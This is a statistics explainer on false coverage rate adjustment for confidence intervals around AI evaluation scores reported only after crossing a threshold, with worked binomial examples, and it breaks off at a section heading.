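# False coverage rate control for AI evaluation results published only after a threshold is crossed

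## Why does publishing only high scores make their intervals unreliable?

The false coverage rate is the expected share of reported confidence intervals that miss the values they should contain, when researchers compute many intervals and report only some of them after looking at the results. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2005) introduced it in *False Discovery Rate-Adjusted Multiple Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters*, along with a method of widening the reported intervals to keep this share below a chosen level.

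The same situation can arise in AI testing. Suppose a laboratory tests its models many times and publishes a score only when it reaches a threshold that marks a capability as worrying. Each published score comes with an interval and a stated reliability, usually 95%. The stated reliability would be about right if the laboratory published every interval. When it publishes only those for high scores, the actual reliability can be much lower, and in some cases it is zero.

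### Runs, scores and sampling error

An evaluation run tests one model, in one setup, on one set of tasks, and gives one score. In the simplest case, the score is a success rate, the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Suppose a laboratory carries out 40 runs of 100 attempts each and publishes intervals only for runs with 20 or more successes. Four runs qualify, including one with 24 successes and one with 35. The 40 runs are the candidate runs (m = 40), the four published runs are the reported runs (R = 4), and the requirement of at least 20 successes is the selection rule.

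Runs of this size are common. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that specialised tests of advanced models often have only tens to hundreds of examples, because good examples are expensive to write. *LEAF* (2026), which tests whether AI agents that control robots notice and repair their own failures, gives each model 120 task instances.

A score from 100 attempts only estimates the model's true success rate, the share of attempts that would succeed if it made an unlimited number under the same conditions. The gap between the score and the true rate is sampling error. Part of this error arises because models do not always do the same thing twice. In *LEAF*, fresh agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted task instances the model had already failed, and repeated attempts under the same conditions had the same outcome in 52 of 72 pairs.

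*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) argues that evaluations are experiments and that evaluators should report their uncertainty as other experimenters do. The usual measure is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. For a success rate p measured on n independent attempts, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the run with 20 successes in 100 attempts, it is √(0.20 × 0.80/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The normal approximation treats sampling error as following a bell curve, on which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The 95% confidence interval for this run is therefore 20% ± 7.8 percentage points, or 12.2% to 27.8%. The interval is 15.6% to 32.4% for the run with 24 successes and 25.7% to 44.3% for the run with 35.

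Coverage is the probability that an interval contains its target. If the laboratory repeated the run many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. The figure is approximate even before any selection. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests whose true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and found that nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 attempts. They recommend other formulas, such as the Wilson interval, whose coverage stays closer to 95%. The normal approximation is easier to follow by hand, and the choice of formula matters little for the problem of selection.

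The choice of target matters more. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. An interval formula that suits one target can fail for the other. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) cites a finding from repeated coding tests that an interval pooling all attempts was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones. The running example avoids this problem by assuming that every attempt in a run is independent and has the same chance of success.

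A confidence interval estimates a fixed unknown quantity. Someone who wants to know what score the same model would get on a repeat test needs a prediction interval, which is a range for a result not yet observed. Contini, Spence and Stanley explain in *Introducing prediction intervals for sample means* that this interval has to be wider because it must allow for sampling error twice, in the score already obtained and in the score to come. The formula in *PREDICTION LIMITS*, a page of NIST's statistical software documentation, replaces 1/n with 1/n + 1/m, with n for the size of the first sample and m for the size of the new one. If a model scores 20% on 100 attempts and the repeat test also has 100, the standard error grows by a factor of √2, from 4 to 5.7 percentage points, and the 95% prediction interval runs from 8.9% to 31.1%.

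### What the threshold does to coverage

If the laboratory always published the interval for a run whose true success rate is 12%, the interval would contain 12% about 95% of the time. It would miss only when the score was 6 or below, or 20 or above.

Only scores of 20 or above are published. The interval for a score of 20 starts at 12.2%, and the intervals for higher scores start higher. Every published interval for this run therefore lies entirely above the true rate, so coverage given publication is zero.

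How often would such a run reach the line? Its standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88/100), or 3.25 points, so a score of 20% is about 2.5 standard errors above the truth. The normal approximation puts the chance of that at 0.7%. The approximation is poor so far out in the tail, and the exact binomial calculation gives 1.5%, about one run in 68. That is rare for a single run. But if all 40 candidate runs had a true rate of 12%, the chance that at least one would be flagged is 45%, and whatever the laboratory then published would be wrong. (Four flagged runs, as in the example, would turn up only about three times in a thousand, so some of the 40 true rates are probably higher than 12%. The count alone does not reveal which.)

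A better formula for the interval does not help. The Wilson interval for 20 successes in 100 starts at 13.3%, so it too misses a true rate of 12% every time. Better formulas correct the coverage of intervals that would be published whatever the score, but the problem here comes from selecting which intervals to publish.

Prediction intervals have the same problem, but less severely. If a run with a true success rate of 12% scores exactly 20, a repeat test will fall below the prediction interval, with 8 or fewer successes, about 14% of the time. A reliable 95% interval would miss only 5% of the time, counting misses on both sides.

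### The winner's curse

Publishing only high scores distorts the published scores as well as their intervals. Among runs with a true rate of 12%, those that reach the flagging line score about 21% on average. That is 9 points too high, but the interval extends only about 8 points on either side of the score.

This inflation is generally called the winner's curse. Thaler (1988) traces the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. When several companies bid for the right to drill on a tract of land whose value is uncertain, the highest bidder tends to be one that has overvalued it. *On Competitive Bidding* quotes a passage explaining that the companies' estimates may be right on average over all the tracts but too high for the tracts they win. A threshold selects evaluation scores in a similar way. A randomly chosen run's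 score is about as likely to be too high as too low, but a run with a modest true rate is flagged only if its score is too high.

*Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) describes a fallacy in which a researcher reasons that because a small, noisy study had little chance of a significant result, the significant result it found must reflect a strong effect. In a small study, noise alone can push the estimate of a weak effect past the significance threshold, and the estimate then exaggerates the effect. It would be the same mistake to infer strong performance from a flagged run because it had little chance of being flagged.

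Selective publication distorts estimates most when the true effect is smallest. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) simulates the "file drawer" problem, in which researchers publish only significant results. When the true effect is near zero, the ordinary estimate, computed from the same data used to decide publication, is extremely biased.

### Why the damage depends on the truth

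Benjamini and Yekutieli simulated 200 estimates of an effect, each with a standard error of 1. They kept only the estimates that differed significantly from zero, built ordinary 95% intervals around them, and repeated the process for different values of the true effect.

| True effect | Coverage among significant results |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | .60 |
| 1 | .84 |
| 2 | .95 |
| 4 | .97 |

The zero in the top row follows from the definitions. An estimate is significant when its 95% interval excludes zero, so if the true effect is zero, the interval for every significant result excludes the true effect.

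The other rows follow from counting. With a true effect of 1, about 17.0% of all estimates are significant. This consists of 14.35 percentage points whose intervals cover the true effect and 2.65 whose intervals miss it, so coverage among significant estimates is .84. An ordinary 95% interval is too high 2.5% of the time, and nearly all of these errors remain after selection because an estimate that is far too high is also significant. Most of the discarded estimates have intervals that cover the true effect. With a true effect of 4, the test discards only about 2% of the estimates, nearly all of them too low for their intervals to cover the true effect, so coverage rises slightly above 95%.

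van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that the tipping point lies at even odds. The usual interval covers too rarely among significant results whenever the chance of reaching significance, known as the power, is below 50%. They also proved that the relative exaggeration of the estimate grows as the power falls.

The running example has the same shape. These figures use the exact binomial distribution with the normal-approximation intervals:

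| True success rate | Chance of being flagged | Average score when flagged | Coverage with every interval published | Coverage with only flagged runs published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.5% | 21% | 95% | 0% |
| 13% | 3.2% | 21% | 94% | 46% |
| 15% | 11% | 21% | 93% | 89% |
| 20% | 54% | 23% | 93% | 96% |
| 30% | 99% | 30% | 95% | 96% |

A difference of three percentage points in the true rate raises an interval's coverage from zero to about 90%. A reader cannot tell which case applies without knowing the true rate, which the run was supposed to measure. The published score is not a usable substitute, because flagged runs score about 21% on average whether their true rate is 12%, 13% or 15%. A reader who took 21% as the true rate would look near the bottom of the table, where coverage seems fine.

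Reporting only the largest of several estimates produces a similar pattern. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated this rule with a 90% interval around the reported estimate. The interval contained the truth in less than 1% of 2,000 simulated datasets when there was no real signal, in 78% when the signal was of medium strength and in 89% when it was strong. With a strong signal, the best candidate nearly always has the largest estimate, so luck has little influence on which result is reported. Similarly, the flagged run with 35 successes is less of a worry than the one with 24, because a run with a true rate near 35% would almost always have crossed the threshold.

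### An example from medicine

Selective reporting like this is common in many fields, often without anyone hiding anything. Benjamini and Yekutieli give an example from *Intake of carotenoids and retinol in relation to risk of prostate cancer* (1995). The study followed 47,894 men who had filled in a diet questionnaire, and recorded 812 new cases of prostate cancer between 1986 and 1992. Benjamini and Yekutieli say the researchers examined about 130 foods and drinks. The abstract gives three intervals, all for tomato products or lycopene, a pigment found in tomatoes.

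The most quotable result concerned tomatoes, tomato sauce, tomato juice and pizza taken together. Men who ate more than ten servings a week had a relative risk of 0.65 compared with men who ate fewer than one and a half, meaning their rate of prostate cancer was 35% lower after the researchers allowed for other factors. The 95% interval was (0.44, 0.95), which narrowly excluded 1, the value for no difference. Benjamini and Yekutieli's adjustment widens intervals to account for reporting only a few results out of many candidates. It changed this interval to (0.37, 1.17), which includes 1.

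An interval that includes 1 does not show that the association was false, and later data from the same men supported it. *A prospective study of tomato products, lycopene, and prostate cancer risk* (2002) also found lower risk among frequent eaters of tomato products in the new cases from 1992 to 1998. For 1986 to 1998 as a whole, the relative risk for high against low lycopene intake was 0.84, compared with 0.79 in the first report. This move toward 1 is consistent with the winner's curse but is only weak evidence of it, because the longer period includes the original cases and the later analysis averaged three questionnaires instead of using one. A meta-analysis of 42 studies, summarised in *Phytochemicals in Cancer Treatment and Cancer Prevention*, also found an association, but a small one, with risk 1% lower for each additional 2 mg of lycopene in the diet.

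## What is the false coverage rate, and how is it controlled?

Suppose a laboratory reports R runs, and the intervals for V of them miss the true success rate. The share of reported intervals that miss is V/R. When no run qualifies, R is zero and V/R has no value, so Benjamini and Yekutieli count the share as 0. The false coverage rate (FCR) is the expected value of this share:

FCR = E[Q], where Q = V/R if R > 0, and Q = 0 if R = 0.

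The expectation is an average over imagined repetitions. In each one, the laboratory carries out all 40 runs afresh, applies the same selection rule and publishes an interval for every run that qualifies. If four runs are reported and one of their intervals misses the true success rate, Q = 1/4. If no runs are reported, Q = 0. The FCR depends on the unknown true success rates, so a method controls the FCR at level q only if it keeps the FCR at or below q whatever those rates are.

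When the FCR is 5%, the chance that at least one published interval misses its target can be higher. For example, if one of four intervals missed in 20% of repetitions and none missed in the rest, the FCR would be 0.20 × 1/4 = 5%. Simultaneous coverage is a stricter standard that requires a 95% probability that all intervals in the set contain their targets. According to *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), which constructs confidence intervals for language models' ranks, intervals with simultaneous coverage stay valid under any selection but are typically wider.

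### Missed intervals and false discoveries

The FCR has the same form as the false discovery rate (FDR), which Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced in 1995 for hypothesis tests. A discovery is a null hypothesis, such as "this drug has no effect", that researchers reject. The FDR is the expected share of discoveries that are false, again counted as zero when there are no discoveries. *Selective inference in complex research* (Benjamini, Heller and Yekutieli, 2009) illustrates the appeal of controlling a share with a screen of 100 possible discoveries, in which three false discoveries would be bearable if researchers made 60 discoveries but not if they made only four.

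Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure works on p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and rejects the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, this keeps the FDR at or below q. The adjustment for intervals uses the same fraction, kq/m, with R in place of k.

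The FDR counts only discoveries where there is no effect, whereas the FCR also counts intervals that miss the true size of a real effect. When researchers select effects by the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and use intervals that are symmetric about the estimate, the adjusted intervals never include the null value. The interval for every false discovery therefore misses the true value, so keeping the FCR below q also keeps the FDR below q.

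In a simulation by Benjamini and colleagues, coverage was far lower among selected results than among all candidates. They generated 400,000 true effects with one noisy estimate of each, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selected 58. Unadjusted 95% intervals contained the true effect in 94.9% of all 400,000 cases but in only 6 of the 58 selected. The adjusted intervals contained it in 57 of the 58.

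### The adjustment step by step

Benjamini and Yekutieli start from any standard method for building an interval for a single run at a chosen level. Their procedure then has three steps.

1. Apply the selection rule to the results of all m candidate runs. This gives the R reported runs.
2. For each reported run, hold the results of the other m − 1 runs fixed and go through every result that this run could have had. Keep only the results that would have led the laboratory to report it, and find the smallest number of runs that the rule would have reported in any of those cases. This number is R-min.
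3. Build the interval for that run at level 1 − R-min × q/m.

With a fixed threshold, the second step is trivial. In the running example, three runs besides the one with 24 successes had at least 20. If that run had scored 20, 50 or 100 instead, the laboratory would still have reported four runs, so R-min is 4, the same as R.

R-min equals R whenever a run's own result affects whether the laboratory reports that run, but not how many others it reports alongside it. This holds for a rule that always reports the k highest scores, because the total is always k. *Selective Sign-Determining Multiple Confidence Intervals with FCR Control* (Weinstein and Yekutieli, 2014) gives the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure as another example. Once the procedure rejects a hypothesis, lowering that hypothesis's p-value does not change the number of rejections. In such cases, the laboratory can use the level 1 −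 Rq/m without searching for R-min.

Other rules do require the search. Suppose the laboratory reports every run with 20 or more successes, except that if any run reaches 40, it reports only the highest one. If four runs score 20 or more and the highest score is 35, the laboratory reports all four, so R = 4. But if any one of the four had scored 40, the laboratory would have reported only that run. R-min is therefore 1 for all four runs, and each needs a 99.875% interval instead of a 99.5% one. The exception widens the intervals even though no run reached 40.

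The procedure thus depends on what the laboratory would have done with results it did not get. In *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals*, Xu, Wang and Ramdas (2022) argue that this information is often unavailable. If a scientist develops the selection plan while exploring the data, or a manager chooses what to report, nobody can work out R-min.

One fallback is to assume the smallest possible R-min. This is 1, because a reported run always counts itself, so the level 1 − q/m always keeps the FCR at or below q. This is the Bonferroni adjustment. Weinstein and Yekutieli point out that if each of m intervals misses with probability at most q/m, the chance that any of them misses is at most q, and the FCR cannot exceed that chance. Benjamini and Yekutieli also give a version for unknown selection rules, which replaces R with R/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m). For 40 runs the sum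 in brackets is 4.28, so this version gives slightly wider intervals than Bonferroni when four runs are reported, and narrower ones when five or more are. Xu and colleagues show that the unadjusted level 1 − Rq/m works for any selection rule if the researcher uses a class of intervals built from measures of evidence called e-values.

### Why it works for independent runs

The proof divides the FCR into contributions from each candidate run. A run contributes 1/R to Q if the laboratory reports it and its interval misses the true value, and 0 otherwise. The FCR is the sum of the m expected contributions, so if each is at most q/m, the FCR is at most q.

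If the results of all the other runs are held constant, R-min for a given run is a fixed number, r. It does not depend on the run's actual score, because it is defined over every score the run could have had. The level of the interval, 1 − rq/m, is therefore set before the run's score is known.

If the runs are independent, fixing the other results doesn't change how this run's score varies around its true rate. With correlated runs, this step of the proof can fail. Under independence, an interval at level 1 − rq/m misses the true rate with probability at most rq/m, and the probability that it misses and the laboratory also reports it is no larger.

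Whenever the laboratory does report this run, it reports at least r runs in total, since r is the minimum. A miss then contributes at most 1/r to Q. The expected contribution is at most

(1/r) × (rq/m) = q/m.

The r cancels, so each contribution is at most q/m whatever the other runs' results were, and therefore also on average over them. The m contributions add up to at most q.

The cancellation explains the form of the adjustment. When a laboratory reports more runs, each miss is a smaller share of the total, so each interval can have a proportionally higher chance of missing. The cancellation also explains why the second step uses R-min instead of R. Under some rules, a run's own score can affect R, so using R would make the level of the run's interval depend on the score the interval is built around.

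The assumption about single intervals is easy to overlook. The adjustment calls for levels such as 99.5% or 99.875%, and a formula that is accurate at 95% may be less accurate there. Take again the case in which all 40 runs have a true success rate of 12% and the laboratory reports only flagged runs. Every unadjusted interval it publishes misses, so the FCR is 45%, the chance that any run is flagged. The FCR after adjustment at q = .05 depends on the formula:

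| Formula for the adjusted interval | FCR when all 40 true rates are 12% |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.2% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 1.2% |
| Wilson | 6.1% |

These figures come from exact binomial calculations. All three formulas remove most of the problem, but the Wilson interval's false coverage rate is slightly above the 5% target because its coverage falls a little short of the stated figure at these extreme levels. The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this because it uses the binomial distribution directly and never has less than its stated coverage.

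The very low figure for the normal approximation is partly luck. At a true rate of 12%, most of its errors come from scores that are too low, which the laboratory never flags. At a true rate of 88%, a nominal 99.5% interval misses 1.6% of the time, over three times as often as it should, and nearly always because the score is too high. A laboratory that flags high scores on easy tasks should not rely on the normal approximation.

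### How much wider the intervals become

In the running example, with q = .05, the level is 1 − 4 × .05/40, or 99.5%. The adjusted intervals extend 2.81 standard errors on either side of the score instead of 1.96, which makes them about 43% wider.

The adjustment widens the normal-approximation interval from 16–32% to 12–36% for the run with 24 successes, and from 26–44% to 22–48% for the run with 35. The adjusted interval for the second run still lies entirely above 20%, the success rate that corresponds to the flagging threshold. The interval for the first run included 20% even before the adjustment.

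The widening depends on how many runs the laboratory reports. The following table keeps the score at 24 successes and the number of candidate runs at 40:

| Reported runs (R) | Level of each interval | Extra width | Interval for 24 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.875% | 65% | 10–38% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 43% | 12–36% |
| 10 | 98.75% | 27% | 13–35% |
| 20 | 97.5% | 14% | 14–34% |
| 40 | 95% | none | 16–32% |

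The model's performance is the same in every row, and only the other runs' results differ. Those results affect the width of this model's interval, even though they provide no information about the model, because the FCR is an average over the reported intervals and the adjustment sets each interval's width according to how much it counts in that average.

Goeman and Solari (2022), in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, regard this as a paradox of the measure. An analyst who reports more results gets more intervals and narrower ones, and so has an incentive to report as many as possible. A laboratory could lower its threshold from 20 successes to 15, report more runs and get a narrower interval for the run with 24, without testing that model again. The calculation would be valid if the laboratory had fixed the lower threshold in advance. If it chose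 the threshold after seeing which one gave attractive intervals, that choice would be part of the selection rule, and R-min could be smaller than R.

The intervals widen slowly as the number of candidates grows, because the tails of a bell curve are thin. Benjamini and colleagues applied the adjustment to a type 2 diabetes study that had reported ten genetic locations out of about 400,000. This is one in 40,000, compared with one in ten in the running example, yet the adjusted intervals are only about two and a half times as wide as the originals. The strongest association had an odds ratio of 1.37 (1 would mean no association), and its interval widened from 1.31–1.43 to 1.23–1.53. None of the ten adjusted intervals extended below 1, although two started at 1.00 after rounding.

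A common criticism is that the adjustment makes intervals wider than necessary. Zhao (2022), in *General ways to improve false coverage rate-adjusted selective confidence intervals*, describes the adjusted intervals as widely used but "uniformly inflated". In the running example, the interval for 35 successes is widened by the same 43% as the one for 24, although the run with 35 was far less likely to have crossed the threshold by luck.

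The adjustment also widens both ends of the interval, although reporting only high scores mainly risks making the interval too high. Frostig and Benjamini (2025), in *Improving the false coverage rate adjusted confidence intervals*, treat the two ends differently when results are selected for passing a threshold in one direction. The end nearer the threshold stays similar to that of the 2005 interval, and the far end to that of an unadjusted interval. For the run with 24 successes, this would give roughly 12–32% instead of 12–36%. They prove that these intervals still control the FCR when the estimates are independent. The method changes the lower end little, and that end matters most for judging whether a worrying capability is real.

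### How close the FCR comes to its limit

Benjamini and Yekutieli also report the FCR from their simulation of 200 estimates, for ordinary 95% intervals around significant results and for a Bonferroni version that uses .05/200 instead of .05 in both the tests and the intervals.

| True effect | FCR, unadjusted | FCR, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | .05 |
| 0.5 | .40 | .03 |
| 1 | .16 | .02 |
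| 2 | .05 | 0 |
| 4 | .03 | 0 |

The unadjusted false coverage rates are 1 minus the earlier coverage figures. With 200 estimates, at least one is almost always significant, so the rule that counts empty reports as zero barely lowers these rates.

The Bonferroni intervals stay within the limit for two different reasons. When the true effect is zero, every Bonferroni interval that the researcher reports misses it. The FCR is still only .05 because the researcher reports nothing in about 95% of repetitions, and these count as zero. When the true effect is 2 or 4, the researcher usually reports many intervals, and almost all of them contain the true effect. The FCR is then practically zero, so the intervals are longer than the 5% target requires.

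The adjustment based on R avoids this excess. With Benjamini–Hochberg selection on independent estimates, it keeps the FCR from falling below q/2, so with q = .05 the FCR lies between 2.5% and 5%. The lower bound comes from errors on one side of the truth. Suppose the true effect is positive and the estimate is so far above it that the adjusted interval misses it. That estimate is also far enough from zero for the procedure to select it, so selection never removes these errors. They account for half of the permitted misses, and applying the steps of the proof to them gives q/(2m) for each candidate and q/2 in total.

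The bound relies on errors being equally likely on both sides, as they are with an exact normal distribution. In the running example, with a true rate of 12% and 100 attempts, an adjusted normal-approximation interval is much less likely to be too high than the formula implies. The FCR can therefore be 0.2%, even though every interval that is too high belongs to a flagged run.

### Three publication policies

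The adjustment depends on which of several rules a laboratory uses to choose the high scores for which it publishes intervals. If it reports only flagged runs, R varies between sets of results, and R-min equals R. With four flagged runs, it should publish 99.5% intervals.

If the laboratory always reports the k highest scores, R and R-min both equal k. With k = 4 in the running example, it would publish the same four runs with the same 99.5% intervals as under the flagged-only policy. The policies would differ in a round of testing in which every score was low, because the top-k policy would still publish four intervals. With k = 1, the confidence level is 1 − q/m, the full Bonferroni adjustment. The laboratory then reports exactly one interval, so the FCR is the chance that the interval around the highest score misses the true value. Weinstein and Yekutieli use this case to show that ordinary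 intervals do not control the FCR in general.

The laboratory could also report all 40 runs if any one of them is flagged, and none otherwise. It would then report a given run only when it reports all 40, so R-min is 40. The confidence level is 1 − 40 × .05/40 = 95%, so the intervals need no widening.

A simple argument shows, without the general proof, that the FCR is at most 5%. If the laboratory always published all 40 intervals, the expected share of misses would be the average of the 40 individual chances of missing, each of which is at most 5%. Under the actual policy, the laboratory publishes nothing when no run is flagged, and the FCR counts those occasions as zero, which cannot raise the average. This argument does not require the runs to be independent.

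The case in which all 40 true rates are 12% shows how much the policies differ. The figures below use the normal approximation:

| Policy | Level required in the running example | FCR with 95% intervals | FCR with adjusted intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report flagged runs only | 99.5% | 45% | 0.2% |
| Report the top four | 99.5% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Report all 40 once any is flagged | 95% | 3% | 3% |

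Before adjustment, the top-four policy has a lower FCR than the flagged-only policy because it usually publishes several scores below 20, whose intervals contain 12%. Reporting everything lowers the FCR further by adding more intervals that are mostly right. The 95% intervals for the flagged runs still miss every time.

Confidence intervals can have the right coverage on average while covering too rarely for the highest-ranked results and too often for more moderate ones. *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017) makes this point about both ordinary intervals for a full set of candidates and FCR-adjusted intervals for a selected subset. Readers are usually most interested in the highest-ranked results.

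A laboratory that publishes all 40 intervals makes a second selection if its summary quotes only the four flagged runs. When presenting a subset of ordinary intervals, Goeman and Solari advise adjusting for the size of that subset, using a level of 1 − Rq/m to control the FCR or 1 − q/m for simultaneous coverage. The full list can keep its 95% intervals, but the four in the summary need 99.5% intervals to control the FCR. The same applies to a journalist or regulator who picks out the high scores from the list, although they know there are 40 intervals and can make the adjustment themselves.

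## What does the guarantee mean when few runs are ever flagged?

The false coverage rate (FCR) is an average over rounds of testing, and a round counts as free of error if the laboratory publishes nothing. Such rounds have little effect on the average unless flags are rare. In that case they dominate it, and the FCR can stay low even if most published intervals are wrong.

### One candidate run

The extreme case is a laboratory with a single candidate run (m = 1), which publishes the interval only if the run has 20 or more successes. The share of reported intervals that miss can then only be 0 or 1. It is 1 when the laboratory reports the run and the interval misses the true success rate, so

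FCR = P(reported and misses) ≤ P(misses).

When m = 1, an ordinary 95% interval already keeps the FCR at or below 5%, because it misses with probability at most 5%. The Benjamini–Yekutieli adjustment does not widen the interval either, since with R-min = 1 the level is 1 − 1 × .05/1 = 95%.

If the run's true success rate is 12%, every interval the laboratory could publish for it is wrong, but the FCR is only 1.5% because the run has only a 1.5% chance of being flagged. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) makes the general point for prediction intervals that, with one test case, any interval with the right coverage before selection also satisfies the FCR, which therefore "does not address the selection issue".

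Suppose that 40 laboratories each test one model once, and that every true rate is 12%. Each laboratory meets the 5% limit with an unadjusted interval. There is still a 45% chance that at least one of them publishes, and every interval they publish misses the true rate. If one laboratory had carried out the same 40 runs, with the same scores, and flagged only one, it would have needed a 99.875% interval for that run.

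### When most batches produce no report

Larger batches have the same problem in a weaker form. A batch here is the set of m candidate runs over which the laboratory calculates its adjustment. Some repetitions of a batch lead to at least one report and the others to none, so the FCR splits into two parts:

FCR = P(R > 0) × E[Q | R > 0] + P(R = 0) × 0.

E[Q | R > 0] is the expected share of misses given that the laboratory reported something. Dividing by the probability of a report gives

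E[Q | R > 0] = FCR / P(R > 0).

Weinstein and Ramdas (2019), in *Online Control of the False Coverage Rate and False Sign Rate*, use the term positive false coverage rate for the expected share of reported intervals that miss, counting only batches with a report. If q = .05 and the laboratory reports something in one batch out of five, this rate can be as high as .05/.20 = 25%. Over 100 batches, an FCR of 5% allows the batches' shares of misses to add up to 5. If 80 of them report nothing, all 5 can fall on the other 20, an average of one quarter.

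| Chance that a batch produces a report | Highest expected share of misses among reports, with an FCR of 5% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% or less | 100% |

These are upper limits, and the actual share may be much lower. When all 40 true rates are 12%, 45% of batches produce a report, so the limit is 11%. The FCR with adjusted Clopper–Pearson intervals is then 1.2%, so the expected share of misses among reports is 1.2/45, or about 3%.

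If the 40 true rates are 8% instead, only about one batch in 217 produces a flag. The adjusted Clopper–Pearson interval for the lowest flagged score, 20 successes, starts at 9.1%, and the intervals for higher scores start higher. Every published interval therefore misses the true rate, but the FCR is only 0.5% because so few batches produce a flag.

Tests for dangerous capabilities may well fall in this range. If a laboratory sets its threshold far above what its current models can do, most batches will produce no flag, and the chance of a report will stay small as long as the models lack the capability. The FCR guarantee is therefore weakest when a report is a false alarm. A model that clearly has the capability will cross the threshold in nearly every test, and the limit on the share of misses is then about 5% again. Readers can't tell from a single report which situation produced it. The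 laboratory's record would help, since 10 reports in 50 comparable batches would suggest that the chance of a report is about one in five.

### Why empty batches count as zero

Benjamini and Yekutieli used the unconditional average because no method can guarantee coverage among reported intervals for every selection rule and every set of true values. Suppose a laboratory publishes an interval only if it lies entirely above 20%. If a model's true rate is 20% or less, every published interval misses it. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.99% means fewer intervals are published, but coverage among them remains zero. Xu and colleagues draw the same conclusion from a similar example.

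The unconditional measure is lower when runs are rarely flagged, as it was in Benjamini and Yekutieli's Bonferroni simulation with no real effects. On this view, a method that seldom reports anything when there is nothing to find is working correctly, and the error measure should reflect that.

The argument is weaker for a laboratory with a fixed threshold than for researchers who choose freely what to report. The threshold "20 or more successes" is a known selection rule, and Xu and colleagues accept that a method designed for a known rule can guarantee coverage among the reported cases.

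Geneticists had a similar dispute about the false discovery rate (FDR), which Benjamini recounts in a 2005 lecture, *Multiplicity Issues in Statistical Genetics*. In 1998, Weller and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to genome scans, which test many positions on the chromosomes for links to a trait. They took the FDR as an accurate prediction of how many of their discoveries were real. Zaykin, Young and Westfall objected in 2000 that the FDR can be lower than the expected share of false discoveries given at least one discovery. Weller replied that the chance of at least one discovery was close to 1.

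That reply works for a scan that nearly always finds something, because dividing by a number close to 1 changes little, but it would not work for a test that rarely flags a model. Benjamini agreed with the critics about the inequality but didn't share their preference for a stricter standard that limits the chance of making any false discovery.

John Storey emphasised the conditional measure, known as the positive FDR. The formula for estimating it in Benjamini's lecture divides by 1 − (1 − a)^m, which is the chance that at least one of m independent tests has a p-value below the threshold a when no effect is real. Researchers can calculate this chance in advance because a true null hypothesis gives a p-value below a with probability a. Evaluators can't do the same for a threshold of 20 successes, because the chance that a run reaches it depends on the unknown true rate.

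### Should a batch be a model, a release or a year?

The size of the batch affects how often it produces a report, and so how much the guarantee is worth. Suppose the 40 runs cover the four models in one release, with ten runs each, and the laboratory makes four such releases a year. If every true rate is 12%, an FCR of 5% has these consequences:

| Batch | Candidate runs | Chance of a report | Limit on the expected share of misses among reports |
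|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | 1.5% | 100% |
| One model | 10 | 14% | 36% |
| One release | 40 | 45% | 11% |
| One year | 160 | 91% | 5.5% |

If the batch is a full year, the guarantee means roughly what most readers would assume, that about 5% of published intervals are wrong. Using the year need not make the intervals wider. The confidence level depends on the share of runs flagged, R/m, so a year with 16 flagged runs out of 160 requires the same 99.5% intervals as a release with 4 out of 40. But if the other three releases produced no flags, the share would fall to 4 out of 160, and the intervals would have to widen to the 99.875% level.

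Benjamini found a similar pattern in genome scans of several traits at once. As the number of traits rose from one to eight, the evidence score needed to limit the chance of any false discovery rose from 3.81 to 4.36, while the score needed under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure fell slightly, from 3.08 to 2.89. He concluded that FDR control has no built-in penalty for a more informative study.

A laboratory could exploit this by padding the batch. Suppose it adds 40 runs on easy tasks, and all of them cross the threshold. Now m = 80 and R = 44, so the confidence level falls from 99.5% to 97.25%. The interval for the run with 24 successes narrows from 12–36% to 15–33% without any new evidence about that model. The FCR stays within its limit because most of the intervals for the easy runs contain the true success rate. Goeman and Solari describe the same incentive to report more, but here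 the laboratory changes the candidates instead of the threshold.

For complex studies, Benjamini proposed dividing the analysis into separate research questions and controlling the error rate within each. He added a rule of thumb, which he called somewhat vague, that the FDR also holds for the whole study if it has more discoveries than separate groups of tests. In AI testing, this might mean one group for each kind of danger, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological weapons. But if flags are rare, the rule of thumb may not apply. A laboratory with four groups and one flagged run, for example, has fewer discoveries than groups.

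Statistical theory does not settle whether the batch should be a model, a release or a year. The laboratory needs to fix the batch before it sees the results, or it could choose one based on which runs were flagged. If all four flagged runs belonged to one model, treating that model's ten runs as the batch would give 98% intervals instead of 99.5% intervals. Intervals designed for a known threshold do not require a choice of batch. *Direction Preferring Confidence Intervals* (2024) explains that their coverage holds for each reported quantity, whatever the number of candidates.

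With a year-long batch, a laboratory that flagged a model in January would also have to wait until December to calculate its interval, because the adjustment uses the final values of R and m.

### Setting each level as results arrive

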